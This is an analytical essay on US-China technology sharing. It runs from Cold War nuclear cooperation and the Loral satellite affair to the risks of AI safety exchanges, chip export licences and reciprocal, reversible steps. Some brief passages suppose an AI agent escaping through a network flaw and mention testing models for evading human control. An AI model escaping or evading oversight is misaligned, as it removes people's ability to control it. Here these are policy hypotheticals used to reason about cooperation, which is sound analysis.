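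The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Its wider ban on assistance covers only help to countries it doesn't recognize as nuclear-weapon states, and it recognizes China because China tested a bomb before 1967. Pakistan did not test until 1998 and isn't recognized, so the legal objection to helping it was much stronger.

Contact between the weapons laboratories then grew for more than a decade. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, received five Chinese weapons scientists there in 1988, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. The Chinese let them in although they knew that three of them worked in foreign intelligence analysis. In February 1994 Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University, brought five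 visitors linked to the Chinese weapons programme, including a general, to the American laboratories. The Department of Energy would not let them see the Nevada test site.

Hecker went to China the following month, worried that its nuclear materials might be as poorly guarded as Russia's. He found that safety and security practices at a civilian institute in Beijing were "lax or non-existent". In June he gave the Under Secretary of Energy a paper that proposed collaboration and reported that Chinese weapons scientists had made some overtures about the safety and security of the weapons themselves. A formal exchange programme between the laboratories followed in the mid-1990s.

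Both sides learned from these contacts. Agnew brought back rock samples from Lop Nur because Los Alamos wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion, which helps analysts estimate the size of a Chinese test from a distance. Chinese specialists learned how to measure and account for nuclear material. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories, and Hecker credits them with founding China's safeguards system, the controls that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

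Hecker rejects the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by stealing American secrets. He points out that China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, when its scientists had almost no contact with the West. These dates show that China could build such weapons without American help, but not whether it later stole designs for more advanced warheads, as it was accused of doing in 1999. Hecker is also defending exchanges that he helped to run.

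### A failed launch

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. Twelve days later the Chinese state launch company blamed a broken wire in the unit that tracks the rocket's position and motion. Insurers about to cover another satellite on the same type of rocket were worried about its reliability. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and another American manufacturer, Hughes, joined an outside committee to review the Chinese findings. They had no licence to give this kind of help. After a Defense Department analyst came across the committee's work, the US government assessed the damage and referred the matter to the Justice Department.

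An interagency team found that the committee might have helped China discover the real cause of the failure sooner, and that its advice could strengthen Chinese design and testing and make Chinese rockets more reliable. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* reports that the team was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure and could apply the same approach to every rocket and missile they built.

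The review committee's members didn't have to describe an American missile to show how to reason about broken parts. They did so by checking someone else's reasoning about one. A permissive action link (PAL) doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but making a rocket more reliable improves it for launching both satellites and warheads. The government objected to the same gain in reliability that the insurers wanted.

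The legal and political consequences lasted for years. The Congressional Research Service (1999) records a press allegation that politics had influenced a government decision in Loral's favour, since its chairman was the largest personal donor to the Democratic National Committee for the 1996 election. In February 1998, President Bill Clinton had allowed Loral to export another satellite to China. The Congressional Research Service (2001) notes press claims that this undermined the criminal investigation by permitting help similar to the help under investigation. In autumn 1998, Congress moved the licensing of satellite exports back to the State Department. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing settled for $32 million in 2003 (Congressional Research Service, *China*).

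It is harder to establish how much the advice helped China. At least three classified studies reportedly found that it had harmed American security. After launch failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 successful launches in a row, but the public record does not show whether the advice helped or China fixed the rocket on its own.

The affair then damaged the laboratory exchanges, although they had nothing to do with it. The House had set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate the satellite launches, but the committee went on to examine twenty years of Chinese technology acquisition. Its Republican and Democratic members unanimously approved a classified report at the end of 1998. Early in 1999 the press reported that Chinese spies had obtained information on American nuclear weapons, and in April the intelligence agencies confirmed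 it. By the time the committee published a declassified version of its report in May, the exchange programme between the weapons laboratories was finished. The government had approved and supervised the programme, and its purpose was sound, but this did not protect it once lawmakers suspected the laboratories of losing secrets.

Cooperation on civilian nuclear security lasted longer. Chinese and American agencies opened a training centre outside Beijing in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises joint projects between Stanford University and Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, including work on protection against nuclear terrorism. But strategic competition has now "derailed official engagement on nuclear security", according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. NTI helped to bring unofficial experts from both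 countries together at the centre in July 2026.

### Complexity or political cost

The obvious alternative to Ding's explanation is that governments share with a rival when doing so is politically safe at home and refuse when it is politically risky. His cases fit this account quite well. Russia in 1994 was weak and fairly friendly, and Congress was already paying to secure its warheads. By the 1990s China's government had crushed the Tiananmen protests, and by the end of the decade it was at the centre of an espionage scandal. Helping Pakistan would have looked like rewarding a country for building a bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

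The Soviet case of 1962 and 1963 is harder for the political account to explain, since the Soviet Union was the main enemy and sharing with it should have been the most politically damaging. Ding can still explain why the sharing happened. An official can describe a simple lock in a speech, which needs no appropriation, export licence or foreign visitors in a laboratory, so opponents had very little to attack.

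China's 1982 request also supports Ding's account, though less clearly. Relations were reasonably good because both countries feared the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration could probably have helped without much political damage. But the basic idea of a PAL had been public for twenty years, so China was presumably asking for more than the idea, and its weapons scientists had only just begun to meet American ones. Ding's account predicts a refusal under those conditions. However, the officials gave a legal reason for refusing, and may simply have been cautious.

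The evidence from the 1990s points the other way. Contact between the laboratories deepened throughout the decade, and Chinese scientists were raising weapons safety themselves by 1994, yet advanced PALs stayed off limits. Ding could reply that these ties were still limited compared with those with the Russians. That may be true, but the reply is hard to test because nobody has said how much contact is enough.

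The two explanations probably work together. Passing on a complex technology takes years of visits, and in any of those years a budget decision, a visa problem or a scandal elsewhere could end the work. A simple idea can be shared before anyone has time to object. Complexity may therefore matter partly because it leaves more time for political events to end the work. Four cases can't confirm this, but the end of the laboratory exchanges is consistent with it.

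### Three ways AI safety work spills over

RAND identifies three ways in which AI safety work can end up strengthening the other side.

Some techniques serve both safety and capability. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score higher. Developers use RLHF to make models refuse dangerous requests, but also to make them helpful and good at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. The method works whatever values the raters hold, so it would work as well for Communist Party ideology as for American ideas of freedom.

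Other safety work, especially tests, can be used to make models more capable. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model could help with a cyberattack writes a set of realistic hacking tasks and scores the model on them. Developers who want a model that is better at hacking can train it on the same tasks and scores. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that a good test can help even developers who never train on it, because they can use it to measure their progress.

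Safety help can also advance capability through the insights it produces, and this route is the least predictable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained model apart to learn how it computes its answers, mostly in the hope of certifying that it is safe. A few of their discoveries have prompted more efficient designs. One line of work found small circuits that let a language model notice a repeated pattern and continue it. Researchers at Stanford then used that ability as a test when they designed H3, an alternative to the standard architecture that needs less computation. RAND notes that such designs are no safer and are most useful to developers short of computing power, such as Chinese firms under American export controls. Nobody planning an interpretability exchange could have known beforehand which findings would lead to such designs.

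AI also complicates Ding's rule that a simple concept can be shared. The idea of a lock on a bomb was easy to explain and safe to share because it did not make the bomb more powerful. In AI, the easily explained idea may itself be the capability. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which noticeably improved language models' results on many tasks when researchers added it to their questions. Evaluators use tricks of this kind to find out the most a model can do, and an American could reveal one in conversation without transferring any tacit knowledge. The decision to share an AI safety idea should therefore depend on how much capability it adds, and its simplicity is a poor guide to that.

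Much knowledge has already passed between the United States and China. American and Chinese researchers co-author more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. An official exchange that repeats published work adds almost nothing to this. The spillover that matters is of unpublished American work, and the leading companies may have a lot of it.

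### Four research areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues have tried to sort safety work by risk more systematically. They consider four risks to a state that cooperates with a rival:

- The work could push forward the most advanced capabilities in the world, including harmful ones, whoever benefits.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets from other fields. To estimate what an AI system could do to the power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
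- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

A senator worried about helping China is mostly thinking of the second risk, and one worried about theft is thinking of the second and third.

They then rate four areas of research against each risk. Verification covers methods for checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computing clusters and software. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

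| Area | Advances the world frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

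Verification is relatively easy to keep apart from capability because it confirms what someone has already claimed. If a company says it used a certain amount of computing power to train a model, a method for checking that figure need not improve the model. The partners can also agree beforehand on what the method may reveal, as countries in the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, agreed on the resolution of the cameras. Some risk remains, since an inspector in a data centre could note how the building is protected, and a partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. To counter the second danger, the researchers suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. The methods are still at an early stage.

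Protocols do even better, because they mostly record what both sides already know. The sides can leave out anything secret, and neither needs access to the other's models. The remaining worry is that governments sometimes use standard-setting bodies to favour their own companies. China has done so, though Bucknall and colleagues treat this as the exception. The two countries also have some agreement to build on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important, Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force.

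RAND similarly recommends that the two countries discuss risk management and incident reporting and probably avoid technical matters. It also says Americans could learn from China, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting.

The ratings warrant some caution. They are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, and one of the two lead researchers works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues of this kind. Nothing scores worse than "moderate", which a sceptic would find suspicious. More importantly, the researchers deliberately did not assess how much cooperation in each area would help. Protocols may score well partly because they transfer little, and exchanging what both sides already know will not make anybody's model much safer.

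By this measure, the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is in the safest category. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is harder to place. Comparing when each side tests, who signs off and what result would stop a release falls under protocols, but comparing the tests themselves falls under evaluations, where the risk depends on the subject. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers involves few secrets, while testing whether it can help build a biological weapon or break into a network involves many. Unfortunately, biological weapons and hacking are the dangers that persuade politicians to talk to a rival.

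Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would take more risk than RAND. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he counts methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, among the most valuable things the two countries could share. He accepts that testing for an ability can be hard to separate from building it. If direct technical exchange seems too dangerous, he would have the two countries discuss general approaches to testing instead.

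### 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable

Sheehan also offers a rule for deciding what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He gives the figures as an illustration and cites no measurement. Whether to share such a technique also depends on several things that the two percentages leave out.

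Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how likely an accident was to begin with. Suppose "25 percent safer" means that the chance of a serious accident with a Chinese model falls by a quarter, and that such an accident would do 100 arbitrary units of harm to Americans. Suppose also that the United States loses 1 unit of advantage if a Chinese model becomes 2 percent more capable. Sharing then does more good than harm only if the original chance of an accident was above 4 percent. If it was 10 percent over some period, the expected harm falls from 10 units to 7.5, and the gain of 2.5 clearly justifies sharing. If it was only 2 percent, the gain is 0.5 and sharing is a mistake.

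The smaller the American lead, the larger the share of it that the US gives up by sharing a technique. Suppose Chinese models improve by 4 percent a month on the scale that gave us the 2 percent, so that the technique is worth about two weeks of progress. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a one-year lead, which is what Trump claimed in September, but a quarter of a two-month lead. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually find most of these techniques on their own, but warns that even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. If they would soon find a technique anyway, though, sharing it would also prevent fewer accidents. Eventual discovery therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit of sharing, and may not change which is larger.

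A rival may also take more risks with a safer model. RAND compares safety techniques to seat belts and brakes, which can lead people to drive faster. A Chinese ministry might connect a more reliable model to the power grid, or an army might put it in a command post, when neither would have trusted the earlier version. If each use becomes 25 percent safer but the model does a third more risky work, the number of accidents stays the same. If it does twice as much, accidents rise by half. The net benefit disappears before accidents return to their old level. In the starting case, with a 10 percent chance of an accident, a one-fifth increase in use is enough.

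| Situation | Harm to Americans avoided | Cost of a stronger rival | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 10% chance of accident, long lead, same use | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Chance of accident only 2% | 0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| Short lead, so the same gain costs three times as much | 2.5 | 3 | -0.5 |
| Model used 30% more because it is safer | 0.25 | 1 | -0.75 |

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer, so "much safer and only slightly more capable" is not enough to justify sharing. But if an accident could be catastrophic, 100 units is far too low, and even a very small chance of one would justify sharing. Even when they agree about the technique, someone who thinks frontier AI might escape human control will usually reach Sheehan's conclusion, while someone who thinks the main danger is a stronger Chinese military usually will not.

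Advocates have a harder time proving the safety benefit than opponents have proving the capability gain. A laboratory can measure a capability gain, such as Sheehan's 2 percent, by running a model with and without a technique and comparing the scores on standard tests. The 25 percent safety benefit is much harder to measure, because serious accidents are rare and developers replace their models before enough of them have happened to count. A senator could therefore cite a test result that shows exactly what China gained, while the official who approved the exchange would be pointing to an accident that did not happen. The Loral engineers were in much the same position, because any launch failures their advice prevented were invisible, while each successful Chinese launch could be used as evidence against them.

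## Reciprocal steps and steps that can be undone

A government that cannot prove in advance that an exchange with a rival is worthwhile can still keep the first exchange small. Advocates of small steps usually have two protections in mind. A reciprocal step is a limited move that one side makes expecting the rival to match it before the next one. A reversible step is one whose effects a government can undo if the rival cheats or the deal collapses.

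A step can be reciprocal or reversible without being both. If Washington and Beijing each published a method of testing models for biological-weapons risk, the exchange would be reciprocal, but neither could take its method back. An American licence to sell chips to a Chinese company is largely reversible, since officials can refuse the next shipment, but it requires nothing from China in return. Reciprocity answers the complaint that only one side is giving something up, but a step must also be reversible to answer the complaint that the concession can never be taken back.

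### Osgood's rules

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, set out the best-known plan for reciprocal steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought that the United States and the Soviet Union each took the other's weapons as proof of hostility, and that formal talks could not break the circle because neither trusted the other enough to sign anything. One side should therefore start alone, with small conciliatory moves. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Under his rules, the side that starts should:

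- keep its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack;
- keep its ability to answer a conventional attack;
- raise the risk of its steps only as far as the rival has reciprocated;
- vary the steps in kind and in place;
- announce each step beforehand, as part of a declared policy of reducing tension;
- invite the rival to answer, in whatever form the rival chooses;
- carry out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything;
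- keep going for some time even without an answer;
- choose steps that are unambiguous and easy to check.

The first three rules let a president tell the public that the country is as safe as before and that he has risked no more than the Soviets have earned. Continuing to make gestures that the Soviets do not return is much harder to defend, because political opponents can keep asking what the other side has done. Tit for tat, the strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the 1980s, largely avoids that question because a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Osgood wanted more patience because a suspicious rival may take the first few gestures for tricks.

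None of the rules requires a step to be reversible. Osgood relied on each step being small and on the nuclear deterrent staying intact.

Even if the rival reciprocates honestly, people at home may not be satisfied. In the 1980s the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked Americans about a proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arms. About 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States when they believed it came from Ronald Reagan, but only 44% did when they believed it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. A president may therefore fail to persuade the public that the rival has matched his step, even when it has.

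### The test moratorium and Kennedy's speech

The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried something like this, but the attempt collapsed the year before Osgood's book appeared. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. The offer was also good propaganda, because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one.

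The moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted nearly three years, under two presidents, while the governments tried to negotiate a permanent ban (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). Doubts about whether a ban could be verified, American pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over public opinion hampered the talks. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States responded with underground tests that September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

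Either side could in principle resume testing whenever it liked, but that freedom was more useful to the Soviet Union, which had secretly prepared a long series of tests during the talks. A step that both sides can undo may therefore be much easier for one of them to undo.

McDonnell concludes from this and two other Cold War cases that cooperation lasts longer when neither side thinks the other will gain an advantage, leaders look years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. He also advises against negotiating in public, which is in tension with Osgood's rule that a government should announce each step. A government could announce what it will do and keep the bargaining private. The Soviet offer of 1958 combined announcement with bargaining, because Moscow publicly attached a condition that was bound to embarrass Washington.

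In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Yet on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The new halt excluded underground tests. The Americans could detect the tests it covered from outside Soviet territory, so it avoided the doubts about verification that had weakened the earlier moratorium.

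Soviet newspapers soon printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. In August they signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, and the Senate approved it the following month. In October Kennedy allowed American wheat sales to the Soviet Union.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these months as a trial of ideas like Osgood's. He argued that the Soviets reciprocated the American gestures, and that the thaw slowed in the autumn when Washington stopped making them, partly because West Germany objected and an election year was coming. He conceded that most of the gestures required little sacrifice. The United States had recently completed a large series of atmospheric tests and needed time to study the results. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader,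 announced a halt in building strategic bombers when production was apparently winding down anyway.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gestures caused the thaw. Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators before Kennedy spoke. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and the Soviet quarrel with China gave Khrushchev his own reason to want calm in the West. The historian Marc Trachtenberg links the test ban to a wider settlement over Germany, which Moscow wanted to keep from acquiring nuclear weapons. With so many possible causes present at once, we cannot tell from this one episode which of them produced the thaw. The episode does show that a president could make the first move without a vote, and that a willing rival could respond in time for him to cite the response when he went to the Senate.

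### The withdrawals of 1991

George H. W. Bush went much further without negotiating a treaty or asking for a vote. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the failed coup in Moscow, he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing, and the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service.

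Bush could do this alone because he had promised Moscow nothing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act applies when a president takes on an obligation to another state, and a president who decides as commander-in-chief to move or retire US weapons does not take one on. The withdrawals also saved money, so they avoided the complaint about spending that was about to defeat the first Soviet aid plan.

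Bush and Gorbachev's cuts to short-range nuclear weapons also sacrificed little military capability. After German reunification, the weapons could hardly have hit anything except allies and newly friendly countries. Both leaders urgently feared that warheads would be lost or stolen as the Soviet Union broke up.

Neither government could inspect what the other had done. American officials have complained for years that Russia never finished its part, and they estimate that it still has 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic warheads. The United States has begun to reverse one of its own steps. In 2018 Donald Trump called for a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, and Congress kept funding it after Joe Biden tried to cancel it.

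The president has no comparable stock of AI models to withdraw, because private companies own them. Export licences are the closest equivalent he controls without a vote.

### Splitting an exchange into ten parts

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1956 why small instalments help people who don't trust each other. If two people each promise a large gift to charity on condition that the other gives too, whoever pays second is tempted to cheat. If they take turns paying small amounts, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money.

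Suppose the United States and China each have something to give, at a loss of 60 units to the giver and a gain of 100 to the other side. If both give, each ends up 40 units better off. If the United States gives everything first and China then gives nothing, the United States loses 60 and China gains 100.

The exchange could instead be split into ten equal parts, with the Americans still going first in every round. Each part is a loss of 6 to the side that gives it and a gain of 10 to the side that receives it. China would gain 10 by cheating in the first round, but 40 by completing all ten rounds honestly. The Americans would lose only 6 if China cheated in the first round. Each completed round leaves them 4 better off, so if China waits until the third round to cheat, they still come out 2 ahead.

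The protection disappears if the first part carries most of the value. If it carries 70% on each side and the other nine parts share the rest, China can gain 70 by cheating immediately, compared with 40 by being honest, and the Americans would lose 42.

| How the sides exchange | American loss if China cheats at once | China's gain from cheating at once | China's gain from an honest exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
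| All at once | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Ten equal parts | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| Ten parts, 70% of the value in the first | 42 | 70 | 40 |

Instalments also work badly near the end. By the ninth round China would gain 10 by cheating and only 8 by finishing honestly. An American negotiator who expects that would stop earlier, which gives China a reason to cheat earlier still. The usual remedy is to have no fixed last round. AI cooperation could continue without one, because each new generation of models would bring new tests and new accidents to discuss.

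Two governments can easily exchange incident warnings in steps, because each warning concerns a single event, but know-how is often hard to divide. If a trick that makes models more capable can be explained in one sentence, the first conversation gives nearly all of it away, however many more meetings are planned. An official who calls an exchange "step by step" should therefore be able to say how much of its value lies in the first step.

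### Snapback and the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the best-known snapback clause, a provision that restores earlier restrictions automatically or easily after a breach. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use. In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted many of their sanctions.

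Russia or China could ordinarily have vetoed any attempt to bring back UN sanctions on Iran, so the negotiators of the nuclear deal reversed the effect of the veto. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and a single veto of that resolution would restore them. Barack Obama's officials could therefore tell Congress that no friend of Iran could block their return. This did not win over the deal's opponents. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 they needed.

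Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 without needing its snapback clause. Congress had never repealed the American sanctions and had only let the president waive them for a few months at a time, so he could reimpose them by ending the waivers. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump objected to the terms themselves, including the expiry dates on some limits and the absence of any limit on missiles. The snapback clause protected the United States against Iranian cheating, but it could not stop an American president who disliked the deal from leaving it.

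Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages about sixty days apart, describing each as reversible. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. It could in principle have diluted the uranium and put the centrifuges back into storage, but its engineers would have kept the knowledge they gained from running more advanced machines.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes in the Security Council, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. The mechanism took effect as written, but Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and the United States, whose participation had made the deal valuable to Iran, had left seven years earlier.

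The Iran case suggests that a deal that is easy to leave after a breach is also easy to leave without one. Supporters need an easy exit to get the deal through, but their opponents can use it if they win the next election. A government could require a published finding of breach, or several months' notice, before withdrawal. The INF Treaty required six months' notice and the United States still left it, so such conditions can delay a determined president but not stop him.

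### Sorting AI steps by what can be undone

For each kind of AI step, the useful comparison is between what a government can stop and what the rival keeps afterwards.

| Step | What a government can stop | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | All future meetings, at once | What it learned about the other side's worries |
| Incident warnings | Future warnings | Knowledge of a weakness, until the owner repairs it |
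| Chip licences | Shipments not yet made | The chips delivered and any model trained on them |
| Joint tests | Future sessions | The test methods and the results |
| Shared know-how | Further visits and teaching | Nearly everything taught |
| Released model weights | Nothing | A full working copy of the model |

Model weights are the numbers a developer gets by training a model. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without the developer's help, so a later change of policy doesn't affect copies already made. Chinese developers publish weights regularly, and Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The developers publish them for commercial and diplomatic reasons and ask for nothing in exchange, so the least reversible kind of sharing is happening outside any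 agreement.

A warning is unusual because the information it reveals loses its value. If the United States tells China that an American AI agent escaped through a particular network flaw, the information endangers the United States only until engineers fix the flaw. A test method keeps its value for longer, though developers could replace a test that the other side had learned to exploit.

The steps that are easiest to undo mostly accomplish the least. Meetings are one example, and the 19 November pledge on military AI is another. Either country could abandon the pledge in a day, and the other might not find out.

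### The H200 licences

Chip sales fall somewhere between steps that are easy to undo and steps that are hard to undo, and in 2026 both governments showed how quickly sales can stop. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Washington had previously allowed, but two generations behind Nvidia's best. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the administration thought controlled sales might slow China's effort to make its own chips without giving up the American lead.

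The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption that it would refuse these chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions that protected American interests. Exports could not exceed half of the quantity that a company sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. China did not have to take any matching step on AI. The sales were therefore reversible but not reciprocal, and calling them part of a step-by-step process of AI cooperation would be misleading.

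China caused much of the reversal by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to push its companies towards domestic ones. By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related older chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that she gave no reason.

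By then the sales had become politically hard to defend in Washington, where chip sales to China are one of the few subjects that draw attacks from both parties at once. On 23 September, while Xi was on his way to the White House, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". The White House replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technology leave the country. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two bills that Republicans had already agreed to put into the annual defence bill. One, sponsored by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require advanced chips to carry location tracking, and a House committee had approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0.

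In the second week of November, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of the sales, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the authorities suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The government had the legal power to cut off Megaspeed all along, but if Trump was right, officials held back because doing so would threaten a relationship they valued. A government may be least willing to undo a reversible step when cooperation is going well, even if the rival is exploiting it.

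On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of American computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Anyone supplying more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H200 chips) to a company with a Chinese parent now needs a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed overseas if a data centre later starts using them for such rentals. Companies already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or stop, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

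Rented computing is therefore easier to take back than sold chips. A government that wanted to offer computing power as a reversible concession would do better to rent it out from places where American law applies than to ship hardware to Shanghai. Losing access would also hurt Chinese companies. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

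Neither method recovers the models that Chinese companies have already trained. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that researchers have found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If they are right, seizing the chips later would not make those models less capable.

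### Cheap steps and believable steps

All of this advice is meant to make cooperation less politically damaging for a leader at home, but a rival trying to judge that leader's intentions may want the opposite. Political scientists reason that a friendly signal is believable only if an insincere leader would not bother to send it, so sending it must require some sacrifice. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) argues that leaders must make this sacrifice themselves. They must act against an important group at home, such as the military or part of the elite, so that they will suffer politically if the gesture fails.

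Bowen tested this on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States between the 1950s and the 1980s. He finds that American policymakers misjudged four of them, including the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria and the troop cuts of 1956. The Soviet state gave up territory and soldiers in those two cases, but he argues that this was not enough because the Americans were looking for signs that Soviet leaders had put their own positions at risk. The Americans correctly judged the arms talks of the 1970s and Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988.

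Nine cases from one rivalry do not settle the matter, and a historian may see more easily than an official at the time who was taking a political risk. Still, the logic is a problem for almost every AI step in the official record. Trump and Xi took no political risk at home by promising to exchange views or to keep a human involved in major military decisions, so each government learns little about the other from those promises. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student-contest essay, treats the 2024 accord on nuclear launch decisions as a modest place to start, but because the accord is so modest, it reveals little about either side.

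George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told reporters in Shenzhen that the two sides might choose something relatively easy in order to show results, and that this "can also build more mutual trust", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He was talking about farm trade, where it is easy to see whether a shipment of soybeans has arrived. Easy AI steps are harder to observe. The Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen thinks that the three summits of 2026 gave Beijing what it wanted, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Easy steps are weak signals because they are consistent with both building trust and stalling.

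Members of both parties attacked Trump for the H200 sales, so by Bowen's reasoning the sales should have reassured Beijing more than any statement about AI safety. Instead the Chinese government held most of the chips at the border. It had reason to be suspicious, because American officials hoped the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. A leader's willingness to face criticism at home is poor evidence of goodwill if the rival believes the leader expects to benefit from the step.

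Sheehan would not rely on signals of intention. He considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. He thinks American officials can often learn from talks whether their Chinese counterparts understand a danger and have put serious work into handling it. A meeting is enough for this, provided both governments send people who know the subject. The officials would still not know whether China will act on what its specialists understand.

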